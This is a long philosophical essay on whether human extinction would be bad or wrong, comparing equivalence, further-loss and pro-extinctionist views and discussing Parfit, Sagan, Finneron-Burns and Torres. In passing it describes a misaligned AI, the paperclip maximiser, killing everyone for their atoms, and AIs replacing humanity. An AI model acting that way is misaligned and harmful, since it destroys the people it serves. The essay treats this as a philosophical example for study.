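# The ethics of human extinction: whether humanity may bring about its own end, and what this means for AI risk

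## Settling what counts as human and what counts as extinction

Humanity is extinct when no human beings exist and none ever will again. Philosophers mainly ask whether extinction would be bad, and whether people could ever be right to cause it or let it happen.

Both questions are recent. Until the nineteenth century, almost nobody in the West believed that humanity could die out. According to the view of nature that scholars call the Great Chain of Being, creation had no gaps and no kind of creature could vanish from it, and Christian doctrine taught that the world would end differently. Georges Cuvier and other naturalists disproved the first idea in the early 1800s, and many educated people gave up the second over the rest of the century. Nuclear weapons, and later engineered pathogens and artificial intelligence (AI), made the questions practical, because people might now cause human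 extinction themselves. Even so, philosophers have explored the full range of positions only since about 2015.

Much of the disagreement about human extinction is real, but some of it comes from how people use the words "human" and "extinction". Suppose that machines displaced everyone next century and went on to build a thriving civilisation. One person would call that the extinction of humanity and another would call it humanity's next chapter, even if they agreed on all the facts.

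### Bad outcomes and wrong acts

Judging whether an outcome is good or bad is different from judging whether an act is right or wrong. An asteroid that killed everyone would be a dreadful outcome even if nobody had done anything wrong. Someone who releases a lethal pathogen has done something monstrous even if it happens to die out before harming anyone. On some views, a generation that chose to have no children might leave the world much worse than it could have been, although none of its members had breached a duty.

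Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, a paper for the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, considers only axiology, the theory of which outcomes are better than others. He is concerned with agent-neutral goodness, which reflects no particular person's standpoint and so gives everyone the same reasons. Other reasons are agent-relative, meaning that they depend on who acts, such as a reason not to kill with one's own hands. Mogensen assumes that axiology bears on what people ought to do, but allows that other considerations may too. So even if a world without people were better than one with them, that alone would not show that anyone may bring it about.

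Calling extinction bad also requires something to compare it with. Mogensen compares complete histories of the world that are identical up to now and differ in whether human beings die out by some chosen date. This leaves aside whether human history has been worthwhile so far. Someone who thinks it would have been better if life had never begun must still work out whether it would be better for humanity to end now than to continue.

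The loss from extinction is best measured against the future humanity would have had if the cause had not operated at all. Someone might mistakenly compare it with the nearest alternative, in which the asteroid strikes a month later, and conclude that extinction on any given day deprives humanity of a month at most and can never be a great tragedy. Mogensen likens this argument to an old puzzle about death. A young woman steps absent-mindedly in front of a bus and dies. If the nearest alternative is that she survives the crash with terrible injuries and dies a few weeks later, then her death that day seems to have deprived her of almost nothing. Hardly anyone believes that. The sensible measure of her loss is the life she would have had if no bus had come, and the same reasoning applies to extinction.

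### Going extinct and being extinct

The philosopher Émile P. Torres, who calls this field existential ethics, divides extinction into two stages. Going extinct is the process or event by which humanity ends, including any suffering and early death it involves. Being extinct is the lasting state that follows, in which no humans exist. The division parallels the one between dying and being dead. A person may dread the pain of dying but feel nothing about no longer existing, or may dread both.

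Nearly everyone agrees that humanity going extinct would be bad, at least insofar as it caused suffering or cut lives short against people's will. Even most of those who would prefer a world without humans accept this, and many of them rule out any method that would hurt or kill. People disagree about whether extinction would also be bad for other reasons.

On the equivalence view, extinction is bad or wrong only because of what happens while humanity is going extinct. Billions of violent deaths would be the worst possible catastrophe, for the same reasons that make smaller catastrophes bad. Being extinct adds nothing bad, and a common reason given is that nobody would be left for it to harm. It follows that if humanity ended with no suffering and no early deaths, nothing bad would have happened. Torres holds this view, with some qualifications, and still regards a violent end as almost unimaginably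 terrible.

On the further-loss view, being extinct is bad beyond the harm of going extinct, so even a painless and voluntary end could be a disaster. Those who hold the view disagree about what is lost. In *Why Prevent Human Extinction?*, Fanciullo (2024) distinguishes the well-being of the people who would have lived from additional values of humanity itself, such as its "final" value, the value it has for its own sake. He argues against relying on the additional values. Many further-loss theorists think the loss is far larger than the harm of going extinct, which is why Derek Parfit thought the difference between 99 per cent of humanity dying and everyone dying was much greater than the difference between peace and 99 per cent dying.

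Pro-extinctionists believe it would be better for humanity to be extinct than to continue existing, whatever they think of the ways extinction could come about. Some hold this view because of the suffering in human lives, and others because of what humans do to animals and the living world. They need not think extinction would be good, since they may consider it only the least bad option.

If a catastrophe killed everyone over the course of a week, people in all three camps would, with few exceptions, agree that things got steadily worse as the death toll rose. They would disagree about what happens once the last person dies. On the equivalence view, the badness stops increasing at that moment. On the further-loss view, it jumps by an amount that depends on how much one thinks was still to come. On the pro-extinctionist view, the situation begins to improve.

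### Whose well-being counts

These positions rest on different theories of what makes one outcome better than another. On the total view, one outcome is better than another if and only if it contains more total well-being. Well-being here means how well a life goes for the one living it. On the person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist.

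Suppose 8.2 billion people live full lives worth 50 units of well-being each, and nobody follows them. The total is 410 billion units. If a second generation follows, equally numerous and equally well off, and this changes nothing for the first, the total is 820 billion. The second history is then much better on the total view. On the person-affecting view, the first history is no worse, because it is worse for nobody who ever lives in it, and the people who would have made up the second generation never exist to miss anything.

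The total view therefore leads naturally to a further-loss view only if future lives are good. If each member of the second generation has a life worth minus 10 units, the total falls to 328 billion, and the same theory favours stopping after the first generation. Some people also reach the equivalence view without relying on the person-affecting view. They start from a theory of right and wrong and ask whether anyone could reasonably object to a principle that permits extinction.

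Adding up well-being requires a rule about whose well-being to include. A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, and a being without moral status adds nothing to the total. Mogensen reports that many philosophers tie moral status to sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Some think consciousness is enough, even without such feelings. Others think that a being with preferences could have moral status even if it experienced nothing, and a minority extend moral status to organisms with no mental life. Philosophers also dispute whether moral status comes in degrees, so that a mouse's pain would count for less than an equal pain in a human. The answers to these questions determine how one classifies a world that machines have inherited.

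### Who counts as human

The simplest definition of humanity is biological. EA Forum's *Human extinction*, a reference entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, defines extinction as the destruction of all members of the species *Homo sapiens*. "Destruction" is an odd word for extinction that happens because people stop having children, but the criterion is clear. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns (2024) notes in *‘Humanity’* that scientists use "human" for the whole genus *Homo*. Both definitions cover the same beings today because every other species in the genus has died out. Under either, humanity goes extinct when its last member dies.

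*Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) defines an existential risk as one where an adverse outcome would annihilate "Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. This definition does not depend on species membership. Finneron-Burns quotes Bostrom's 2013 argument that nobody has grounds to think the biological concept of a species matches what people have reason to value. Bostrom thought that if human beings changed themselves so much that they could no longer interbreed with people of today, this would not necessarily be a catastrophe and might well be very desirable.

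Other writers also define "human" broadly but require more than intelligence. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), use the word for *Homo sapiens* and for any descendants with at least comparable moral status, including members of other species and non-biological beings. Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* (2020) is about threats to humanity's long-term future, includes any new kinds of moral agents to which humans give rise. A being could meet one of these conditions without meeting the other. A human infant matters for its own sake but cannot weigh moral reasons, while an artificial agent might conceivably weigh them without having conscious experience.

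Finneron-Burns doubts that either the species or its capacities are enough, and she develops her own proposal through imagined futures. In Last Man Standing, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and reproduce but can never rebuild the population. In the Stupid Virus, an infection destroys everyone's ability to reason, and with it complex language, art and science. In Hell on Earth, every human lives a wretched life, for example under a worldwide tyranny. The species survives in all three, but she suspects that people who worry about extinction would be no happier with these outcomes than with extinction. She infers that they care about something other than the presence of *Homo sapiens* on Earth.

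The most obvious way to define humanity is by human achievement, ability and flourishing, but machines could then carry it on. Finneron-Burns imagines human minds transferred to computers, or AIs that become conscious, which go on making discoveries and enjoying their leisure with no human alive. Bostrom and Ord accept that humanity would survive in such a future. Finneron-Burns does not, and she recognises that anyone who rejects their view must explain why human bodies should matter as well as what humans can do with them. She draws on Bernard Williams's distinction between objective and subjective value. It can matter to humans that their own kind writes the symphonies, even if it may make no difference from the point of view of the cosmos whether humans or robots do. She therefore defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing, and on that definition it ends in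 all three of her bleak futures and in the machine future too.

The proposal has drawbacks. It sounds strange, even a little callous, to call humanity extinct in Hell on Earth, where billions of people may be alive and suffering. Finneron-Burns complains, with some justice, that nobody can say how many survivors humanity needs to continue, but her own definition raises a similar question about how much flourishing it needs. Her definition also includes things that almost everyone values, which makes it nearly true by definition that the end of humanity would be bad. A pessimist who thought nearly all human lives were wretched, and wanted no more of them, might not count as wanting the end of humanity.

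Her more general argument, that a definition of humanity depends on what one values in humans, survives these objections. Mogensen reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He suggests that someone who wants to preserve humanity as an existing thing of value will naturally count future beings as human to the extent that they resemble present people in mind and body, and will exclude radically alien descendants, while someone who cares about the quality of the values that govern the future will accept alien bodies and minds so long as the changes came about for the right reasons. He also describes a future with no human organisms but with billions of emulated minds, first made by scanning human beings, that keep much the same psychology and live in virtual bodies much like human ones. Although the species would be gone, many people would judge that outcome very different from extinction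 as they ordinarily imagine it.

Mogensen adds that the definitions matter less for dates close to the present, since over a short period the end of humanity, on any concrete reading, is likely to coincide with the end of *Homo sapiens*. That seems right for an asteroid strike next year, but it is less safe to assume for AI, which could both end our species and succeed it.

People disagree about the values, so there is some reason to keep them out of the definition. "Human extinction" is clearer if it just means the end of the species, without implying that this is good or bad. We can then ask separately whether anything succeeds the species and what the successor is like.

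### With successors and without

*AI and the threat of "human extinction"* (Torres, 2023), an opinion article for the magazine Salon, provides terms for doing this. Torres uses "successor" very broadly to mean whatever comes after humanity and takes its place, including an AI that kills everyone and continues to exist. Torres also distinguishes at least six kinds of extinction, three of which bear on AI.

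Terminal extinction happens if *Homo sapiens* dies out forever. Final extinction happens if the species also leaves no successors. Normative extinction happens if there are successors but they lack some attribute or capacity they ought to have.

Torres illustrates the difference with genetic engineering. Over one or two generations, parents produce a new species of heavily modified people, and the remaining members of *Homo sapiens* later die out. This is terminal extinction without final extinction, and it need not involve any violent or early deaths. The case changes if the successors are instead machines that do everything humans do but have no conscious experience. Philosophers call such beings zombies. Anyone who thinks that nothing has value without consciousness will regard the machines' world as no better than one with no successors, and will therefore conclude that normative extinction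 has occurred.

The term "normative extinction" is awkward in that people can agree on every fact about the machines and still disagree about whether it has taken place, because they apply different standards for what successors ought to be. Whether terminal or final extinction has taken place is a question of fact, at least once one knows what to count as a successor.

In the safety literature, a misaligned AI is a system whose goals conflict with human interests. In the stock example, an AI built to make as many paperclips as possible kills everyone because human bodies contain useful atoms. This extinction is terminal because the species is gone, but it is not final because the AI still exists. Torres calls it normative extinction, since a paperclip maker has nothing that would make the future worth having.

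An existential catastrophe is an event that permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential, with or without extinction. In Ord's typology, extinction is one of its three main types. A permanent worldwide tyranny could be an existential catastrophe even if the species survived. The species could also end without an existential catastrophe, if we draw the boundary of humanity where Bostrom does.

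### Five cases

Five cases are enough to compare the definitions. Each starts with a world of 8.2 billion people.

- The asteroid case: an asteroid strikes the Earth and kills everyone. Nobody caused it.
- The pathogen case: a small group deliberately releases a lethal pathogen, and it kills everyone. This is omnicide, the killing of every human being.
- The childlessness case: everyone freely decides to have no more children. Nobody dies early as a result, and after roughly 120 years the last person has died.
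- The successor case: AIs with valuable lives, conscious and at least as well off as people are now, replace humanity. The humans may have dwindled peacefully or died by force; the case fixes only what comes after them.
- The empty-machine case: AIs that experience nothing kill everyone and carry on with their own activities.

For each case, the table shows whether humanity has ended under each of the four definitions and which of Torres's kinds of extinction has occurred. The entries for the first three cases are based on the assumption that no other intelligent life is left on Earth.

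| Case | *Homo sapiens* | Earth-originating intelligent life | *Homo sapiens* and descendants of comparable moral status | Human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing | Kind of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid | Ended | Ended | Ended | Ended | Terminal and final |
| Pathogen | Ended | Ended | Ended | Ended | Terminal and final |
| Childlessness | Ended | Ended | Ended | Ended | Terminal and final |
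| Successor | Ended | Continues | Continues, if the AIs count as descendants | Ended | Terminal |
| Empty-machine | Ended | Continues, if intelligence needs no experience | Ended, if moral status needs experience | Ended | Terminal and normative |

The first three rows are identical. Whether humanity ends through a natural disaster, a mass murder or billions of free decisions is irrelevant to how we define humanity. The cause matters a great deal to whether anyone has done wrong, and on the equivalence view it also determines how bad the outcome is. Knowing that an event is extinction is therefore little help in judging it.

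In the successor case, intelligence carries on without any humans. Finneron-Burns considers this no better than extinction, while on the wider definitions humanity has not gone extinct. But if the AIs took over by killing 8.2 billion people, the harm to those people would be the same whether or not we say that "humanity" lived on in the AIs.

The empty-machine case shows the difference between two easily confused definitions. Read literally, Bostrom's phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" covers a machine that plans and invents while experiencing nothing, so such life would still exist. On Greaves and MacAskill's definition, whether humanity has ended depends on what confers moral status. If sentience is necessary, humanity has ended. If preferences without experience are enough, and the machines have the right kind of preferences, their moral status might be comparable to a human being's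 and humanity could have continued. But Bostrom's definition of existential risk also covers outcomes that permanently and drastically curtail the potential of intelligent life. Someone who thinks that this potential lies in valuable experience can therefore condemn the empty-machine case without calling it an annihilation.

### Agreeing that extinction must be avoided

People who agree that "extinction must be avoided" may want to avoid different things, and this is often overlooked. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Its signatories included OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis and computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. The statement does not define extinction, but most readers probably took it to mean the end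 of the species.

Torres argues that some of the people who give such warnings are instead concerned with avoiding final and normative extinction. On this account, they would not mind terminal extinction, and might celebrate it, so long as the right successors took over. As evidence, Torres quotes Ord's statement that preserving humanity forever as it is now might squander its legacy, and Bostrom's that permanently ruling out any transformation of human nature might itself be an existential catastrophe.

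The quotations support part of the charge, since they show that these writers do not locate the value of the future in *Homo sapiens* as such. But they are not evidence of indifference to the deaths of people now alive, a separate matter on which nearly everyone shares the consensus described above. Someone can want humanity to be free to change and also want unmodified people to live out their lives in peace. Torres also grants that not everyone who signed the statement shares the outlook in question, so the quotations do not establish what any given signatory meant.

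The ambiguity matters little for the disaster that the statement most naturally brings to mind, in which an AI kills everyone and leaves nothing of value behind. On the equivalence view, this would be terrible because of the deaths, and on the further-loss view it would be worse still because of what the deaths cut off. Most pro-extinctionists would condemn the killing too, though they would think the empty world that followed was better than this one. The ambiguity matters more in the successor case. One supporter of the statement may want AI developers to make sure that nothing ever replaces human beings. Another may want them to take great care over what the replacements are like, and may even hope that the replacements come. Both can sign the statement in good faith, but a policy that satisfied one of them could be what the other was trying to prevent.

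## Assessing the harm to people alive at the end

On the equivalence view, only what happens to the people alive at the end matters. Some philosophers argue for this view from a theory of good outcomes and others from a theory of wrong acts, and critics need a different objection to each argument.

### Making people happy

*Utilitarianism and New Generations* (Narveson, 1967) responds to a common objection to utilitarianism, the theory that people ought to promote happiness. The objection is that utilitarians must think everyone has a duty to have as many children as possible, so long as the children would be more happy than miserable. Narveson argued that when the classical utilitarians wanted everyone to be as happy as possible, they meant only that if a person exists, that person should be as happy as possible, which implies nothing about how many people there should be.

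Narveson's main argument is that anyone who claims we have a duty must be able to say whose happiness is at stake. Suppose a couple have a happy child, and leave aside any effect on other people. The birth has increased nobody's happiness, not even the child's, because the child did not exist before and so cannot be happier than before. Narveson imagines a country called Fervia, whose king announces that the general happiness of the Fervians is about to rise because a city of extremely happy Martians will soon join the country. The average will go up, but no existing Fervian will feel any better. He thinks that people who count a happy birth as an increase in happiness make the same mistake as the king.

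People can breach a duty to relieve suffering only if somebody is suffering. A couple who have no child have therefore failed no child, but a couple who have a child knowing that it will be in pain all its life have failed that child, because it now exists and suffers. Narveson concludes that, for a child's own sake, people can have a duty not to create it but never a duty to create it.

On the last page he asks whether a universe with people in it would be morally better than one without. He thinks not, at least on utilitarian grounds. People may prefer the populated universe, but he considers that a matter of taste. Duties arise once there are people to owe them to, and nobody has a duty to create more duties, just as the duty to keep promises does not oblige anyone to make as many promises as possible.

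This is a good answer to the claim that utilitarians must want more people, but a much weaker proof that they should not want more. Narveson assumes that a moral reason must come from a change in somebody's happiness, and supporters of the total view reject that assumption. J. J. C. Smart, a utilitarian Narveson quotes, preferred a universe of two million happy beings to one of a million equally happy ones, and admitted that he did not know how to argue with anyone who felt otherwise. Narveson took the admission as a sign that there was no moral question to argue about. But Smart might have been equally unable to argue with someone who was indifferent to pain, and that would not show that pain raises no moral question.

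Narveson also allowed an exception: people might have a duty to have children if the existing population would suffer unless it grew. He expected such situations to be extremely rare, but the last generation of a dying species could well be in one.

Narveson (1983), in *On the survival of mankind*, later looked beyond utilitarianism and found no duty to perpetuate humanity under contractualism or libertarianism either, because people who do not exist can neither join a contract nor hold rights. Roberts (2025) takes a similar position in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*. She holds that, other things being equal, extinction makes things neither better nor worse, and that the important thing is to do the best we can for each person who does or ever will exist. She calls this "restricted neutrality" because she thinks neutrality about creating happy people is credible only with certain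 restrictions.

### Principles that nobody could reasonably reject

Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, starts instead from T. M. Scanlon's contractualism. On this theory, roughly, an act is wrong if it violates a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. To test a principle, one considers what burdens it would impose from the standpoint of each person it would affect, and compares them with the burdens that other people would bear under the alternatives.

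Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) explain in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* that Scanlon limits which objections to a principle count. An objection must concern what the principle does to somebody, so the objection that the universe would be a poorer place does not count. It must also be an individual's own, so people with small objections cannot combine them into a large one.

Finneron-Burns applies the test to principles that permit extinction. She considers four reasons for thinking extinction wrong.

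1. It would prevent millions of people from being born. She rules this reason out. If everyone follows the principle, the people in question never exist, so none of them bears any burden. She adds that existence is not itself an interest that a possible person could have. It is what someone needs in order to have interests at all.
2. It would mean the loss of rational life and civilisation. She rules this out too, because the loss is impersonal. She cites the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who thought that beauty and knowledge are worth seeking only as far as they contribute to happiness or to the excellence of human life. People alive now might grieve that their progress would come to nothing, but then the objection is to their grief.
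3. It would cause existing people pain or death. This reason passes, since anyone has a strong objection to a principle that allows others to kill them.
4. It would involve psychological traumas, which existing people would suffer. This passes as well.

A reason that qualifies can still be outweighed by a stronger one. Finneron-Burns gives the example of killing in self-defence, where the attacker has a reason to object but the defender has a better one. She also discusses Crake, a character in Margaret Atwood's novel *Oryx and Crake* who sets out to exterminate humanity for the sake of the environment. A colleague suggested to her that the environment might matter so much to Crake's own life that his reason would count as personal. She replies that even then, his reason must surely give way to other people's reasons not to be killed.

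It follows that nobody could reasonably reject a principle that allowed extinction only where it did not harm existing people against their will, so extinction of that sort would not be wrong. Finneron-Burns's conclusion is only about wrongness, and someone could accept it and still think that the peaceful end of humanity would be a great pity.

### Whether people who never exist can object

Beard and Kaczmarek broadly agree that pain, death and trauma make extinction wrong, but they object to the way Finneron-Burns dismisses the people who would otherwise have lived. They draw on Derek Parfit's last paper, in which he held that coming into existence can be good for a person without being better for that person than never existing. Existence is good for a woman who is glad to be alive, even though she would not have been worse off without it, since there would have been no such woman. Parfit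 therefore proposed that an outcome can be worse in one way because it benefits people less, even if it is worse for nobody.

Contractualists could adopt the same idea. They would consider the outcome in which a possible person exists and is glad of it, and treat the loss of that benefit as a ground for rejecting a principle. Beard and Kaczmarek support this with the case of someone who creates a child knowing that its life will be worse than nothing. They suspect that Finneron-Burns would agree that this wrongs the child. Yet the child suffers that harm only by coming into existence. If such a burden can count, they see no reason to exclude a benefit just because it also comes with existence.

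The contractualist can reply that the wretched child exists and can complain about what its parents did, whereas if the parents do not have a happy child, nobody in the resulting world has anything to complain about. Beard and Kaczmarek think this begs the question, since it assumes that only burdens can ground a complaint. They are right that the point needs an argument, but contractualists at least have a reason for distinguishing the two cases. They want people to be able to justify their conduct to one another, and parents who do not have a happy child owe nobody a justification for that.

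Finneron-Burns also replies in a footnote that every combination of sperm and egg is a possible person, and a woman can usually bear only one child at a time. Even people trying to create as many others as they could would leave out thousands or millions. If every one of these possible people could reasonably object, nobody could avoid acting wrongly. Beard and Kaczmarek answer that this follows only if the claims of possible people carry great weight. They would allow contractualists to give benefits that make a life better than it would otherwise have been some priority over the benefit of existing. That removes the worst of the problem, but the contractualist would still have to explain why even a weak claim to exist does not outweigh someone's mild preference not to procreate.

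Even if contractualists admitted such claims, the claims of a trillion possible people would not add up to a trillion times the claim of one, because contractualists compare objections one person at a time. Each possible person's claim would be weighed separately against the objection of someone who did not want to bear a child. Beard and Kaczmarek conclude that contractualism allows, but does not require, denying that possible people have claims.

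### Whether an instant death harms anyone

Both versions of the equivalence view depend on death being a harm. Death is obviously a harm when people die in pain or terror. This is less obvious if everyone dies in the same instant, without pain or warning, perhaps because of a cosmic event that nobody could have detected.

The Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, because while we exist death has not come, and once it has come we no longer exist. If a person must exist to be harmed, then the dead cannot be harmed. An equivalence theorist who agreed with Epicurus would have to conclude that there was nothing bad about this extinction, even though eight billion people would die in a single morning.

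Most people find that incredible. The usual explanation is that death harms people by depriving them of the good life they would otherwise have had. A loss can harm someone who never feels it, as when a man's pension fund is secretly emptied and he never finds out. If 8.2 billion people would each have lived another 45 good years on average, instant extinction deprives them of about 370 billion years of life. On this account, a child usually loses more than a very old person, and someone who faced only unrelieved agony might lose nothing.

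In *The Extinction of the Human Species Won't Matter*, the blogger philosophersbeard applies Epicurus's argument to the species. He or she complains that disaster films dwell on the process of becoming extinct, and so make people too ready to worry about extinction itself. An equivalence theorist can accept this about the species but reject what Epicurus says about individuals, because someone who dies young loses a future, whereas someone who never exists cannot lose anything. This combination makes the equivalence view much more plausible, since it can then condemn an instant extinction as severely as any other mass killing.

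The severity of the harm to people alive at the end is hard to appreciate. Reading out the names of 8.2 billion people at one a second, day and night, would take about 260 years, and we cannot mourn a million people a million times as much as we mourn one. The German philosopher Günther Anders, who wrote about the atomic bomb, argued that people have become able to produce effects far greater than they can imagine or feel. He called these effects "supraliminal", meaning too large for the mind to register, just as subliminal stimuli are too small.

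Equivalence theorists can use this to argue that someone who feels that billions of deaths cannot be all that is terrible about extinction has perhaps not taken in what billions of deaths would be. The American writer Jonathan Schell drew the opposite lesson in *The fate of the Earth* (1982), his book on nuclear war. He also called the deaths of the living an ungraspable loss, but he feared that the thought of it would overwhelm people so completely that they would overlook a separate loss, that of all future generations. Both suggestions are psychologically credible, so the limits of imagination are a reason to distrust strong feelings about the end of the world, whichever view they favour.

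### Knowing that nobody will follow

Schell separated the loss of future generations from the deaths of people already alive by imagining that everyone became sterile. The species would gradually die out, but nobody's life would be shortened. *The fate of the Earth* describes the cancellation of future generations as in a sense even "huger" than the untimely death of everyone alive. Whether Schell was right about that depends on the value of future lives, but his case also raises the question of whether the living would be harmed by knowing that they were the last.

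The philosopher Samuel Scheffler considers how this knowledge would affect people in his book *Death and the Afterlife*. By "afterlife" he means only that other people go on living after one's own death. *After the Meteor Strike*, a review in the London Review of Books, describes his two thought experiments. In the doomsday scenario, you will live out your natural life, but you know that a collision will destroy all human life thirty days after your death. In the infertility scenario, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, all humans have become infertile, and people know that no more children will be born. Scheffler predicts that we would respond to either scenario with "profound dismay" and that much of what we do would lose its meaning for us.

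A person facing doomsday might be horrified simply because her children and friends will die early. The infertility scenario is useful because everyone alive can still expect a normal lifespan, so any dismay must have another source.

Scheffler thinks that many things can keep mattering to us only if we are confident that other people will survive. For example, a researcher might see little point in seeking a cure that is decades away if no one would be alive to use it. Bioethics Today's *The Importance of the Collective Afterlife for Human Values* reports that he extends the idea to political activism, building institutions and protecting the environment, and more tentatively to art, philosophy and even the pleasures of food, drink and sex. He also suggests that valuing something involves wanting it to last. If he is right, the loss of a future could badly damage the lives of people who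 would never see it. Some of the most powerful reasons to prevent a distant disaster may then lie in the concerns of people alive now, as a New Statesman article on future generations notes (2020).

An equivalence theorist can accept all of this, because existing people feel the dismay and Finneron-Burns's list includes psychological trauma. Such trauma makes even a bloodless extinction bad if people know it is coming and do not want it.

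On their own, the thought experiments cannot show more than that. They rest on predictions about how people would feel, and nobody has observed a last generation. Some people might carry on much as before, caring for one another and enjoying their meals. Even if most people did despair, they might be mistaken. In *Human extinction and the value of our efforts*, Trisel (2004) argues that people greatly exaggerate when they claim that life would be pointless without future generations. He thinks our efforts can be significant by reasonable standards even if they have no lasting effect.

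Dismay faces a deeper difficulty as an explanation of why extinction is bad. People in the infertility scenario would presumably give humanity's ending as the reason they were upset, rather than say that their being upset made it bad. If a drug could make the last generation cheerful, the equivalence theorist would have to regard the problem as solved, apart from any objection to the drug, while many people would think the drug had only hidden it. Scheffler's cases do not settle who is right, because both sides expect the same dismay and disagree about whether it is a response to something bad in its own right.

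Everyone also knows that humanity will end some day, but hardly anyone worries about it unless they imagine it happening soon. Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, argues that from an impersonal standpoint it does not matter when humanity disappears. Our concern about the timing is reasonable, but only from our own standpoint. We want successors who will think about us and our work, and this wish can be a decent and central part of a good life, as the ordinary wish for children can be. Lenman holds that it can also become pathological, and that it should give way if the successors could expect to suffer greatly.

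His claim has force because some generation has to be last. If being last is miserable, and the end would be equally bad whenever it came, a delay of a thousand years only moves the misery to other people. But a delay that gave people time to turn a violent end into a gentle one would spare the last generation a great deal of suffering. The claim also depends on the assumption that the lives lived during the thousand years do not themselves make the delay worthwhile, which a supporter of the total view would dispute.

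### Judging the asteroid, the pathogen and the childless generation

The asteroid case is a catastrophe on the equivalence view if death deprives people of something. Warning would make it worse, because people would spend their last months in dread and their plans would become pointless. If death came instantly and without warning, the only harm would be the deprivation, which an Epicurean would deny. A contractualist would find no wrongdoing if nobody caused the impact or could have prevented it.

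The pathogen kills as many people as the asteroid. If it also caused no more suffering, an equivalence theorist concerned only with outcomes would have to call the two equally bad. In practice it would probably cause more, since people would fall ill over days or weeks and see their families die. A contractualist would add that the release clearly wrongs the victims. Each of them could reject a principle that allowed it, because no killer's reason for releasing the pathogen is as strong as a victim's reason to go on living.

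In the childlessness case, the last people might be lonely and would face practical hardship in old age, with nobody younger to look after them. But if they understood this when they chose, nobody imposed it on them. Finneron-Burns's argument implies that they have done nothing wrong, and on Roberts's view the ending does not in itself make the world worse. Universal infertility would also end in an empty world after natural deaths, but equivalence theorists can count it as much worse, because people who wanted children couldn't have them and people who dreaded being last had no say.

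A different asteroid case is harder for equivalence theorists to answer. Suppose that after centuries of peaceful decline humanity consists of a thousand healthy people, who have just decided to repopulate the Earth. An asteroid kills them all in their sleep. Judged by the harm to its victims, this is about as bad as any other disaster that painlessly kills a thousand similar people, and far less bad than an earthquake today that kills a hundred thousand. Equivalence theorists can't appeal to Anders's point about scale, since a thousand deaths are not beyond imagining, or to Scheffler's point, since nobody knew the asteroid was coming. Narveson could say that any preference for the survival of these thousand is a matter of taste. Anyone who thinks the asteroid was worse than the earthquake must believe that something was lost beyond what the victims lost.

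## Assessing the loss of future lives

The thousand people the asteroid killed in their sleep had been about to repopulate the Earth. A supporter of the total view can say that the loss was far greater than a thousand lives, because the asteroid also prevented the lives of all their descendants. The same reasoning applies to humanity today on a much larger scale.

### Peace, a war and a worse war

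Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Nearly everyone would rank them in that order, from best to worst. Parfit expected most people to think the greater difference was between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

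With 8.2 billion people alive, the first step would kill about 8.1 billion and the second another 82 million. If only the deaths matter, the first step is 99 times as bad as the second. Parfit thought the loss of humanity's possible future mattered more. The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If that whole possible history were a day, everything so far would fit into a fraction of a second. The second war would leave no one to continue that history, as the survivors of the first could.

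Parfit expected two very different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians such as Sidgwick thought the destruction of mankind would be the greatest of all conceivable crimes because it would vastly reduce the possible sum of happiness. The other group cares little about sums of happiness but highly values science, art and moral progress. Only the utilitarian argument depends on how many people would have lived and how good their lives would have been.

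### Counting the people who would have lived

The astronomer Carl Sagan had estimated the loss a year earlier, in an article on the climatic effects of nuclear war. Sagan (1983) objected that some people left out everyone who would never be born when they argued that killing everyone would be only about ten times as bad as killing several hundred million. He assumed that humanity would last for roughly 10 million years, which he took to be typical of a successful species, with a stable population of about 5 billion and lives of about 100 years. Over 100,000 successive lifetimes, that comes to 500 trillion people.

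Human extinction would involve both the loss to people alive at the end and the loss of the human future's value. If every life counts equally, the first loss is 8.2 billion lives and the second, on Sagan's estimate, is 500 trillion, about 61,000 times as many.

The exact ratio isn't important. Sagan used the population of 1983. If today's population of 8.2 billion stayed constant instead, the ratio would be 100,000, the number of successive lifetimes in that future. Wilkinson, in *How to neglect the long term*, likewise suggests that our descendants may outnumber us by more than 100,000 to 1. One could also count years of life, since most people killed by a catastrophe have already lived some of theirs. If the people alive now would lose about 370 billion years in total, Sagan's future contains about 135,000 times as many.

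Other estimates are higher. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) quotes Bostrom's estimate of at least 10^16 future lives, which he considered conservative. A population of one billion lasting a billion years would be enough to reach that number, and F would then be about 1.2 million times D.

The number of future lives is much larger still if minds can run on computers. Mogensen explains that such minds might be copied cheaply and reliably, and might have kinds of experience that no biological creature can have. A trillion of them at a time, each living the equivalent of 100 years, would amount to 10^17 lives over Sagan's 10 million years, or 12 million times D. This requires that computers can support minds that matter morally, that somebody will build them in such numbers, and that their lives will be good. They must also count as part of humanity's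 future, which Finneron-Burns would deny. People who find all this too speculative can still accept the figure of 61,000, which counts only ordinary people living on Earth.

Parfit's ranking of the two steps would hold even if the future were much smaller than that. If the survivors of the first war are certain to recover, the second step is greater as long as F exceeds about 8 billion lives, or roughly one more generation the size of ours.

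The assumption that the survivors will recover is more important. Suppose they have only a 30 per cent chance of rebuilding, and that humanity otherwise dies out. The first war then reduces the number of future lives, on average, by 70 per cent of F, or 350 trillion, and killing the survivors reduces it by only the other 150 trillion. The first step is then the greater loss, even on the total view. Parfit's ranking holds only if the survivors have a better than even chance of rebuilding.

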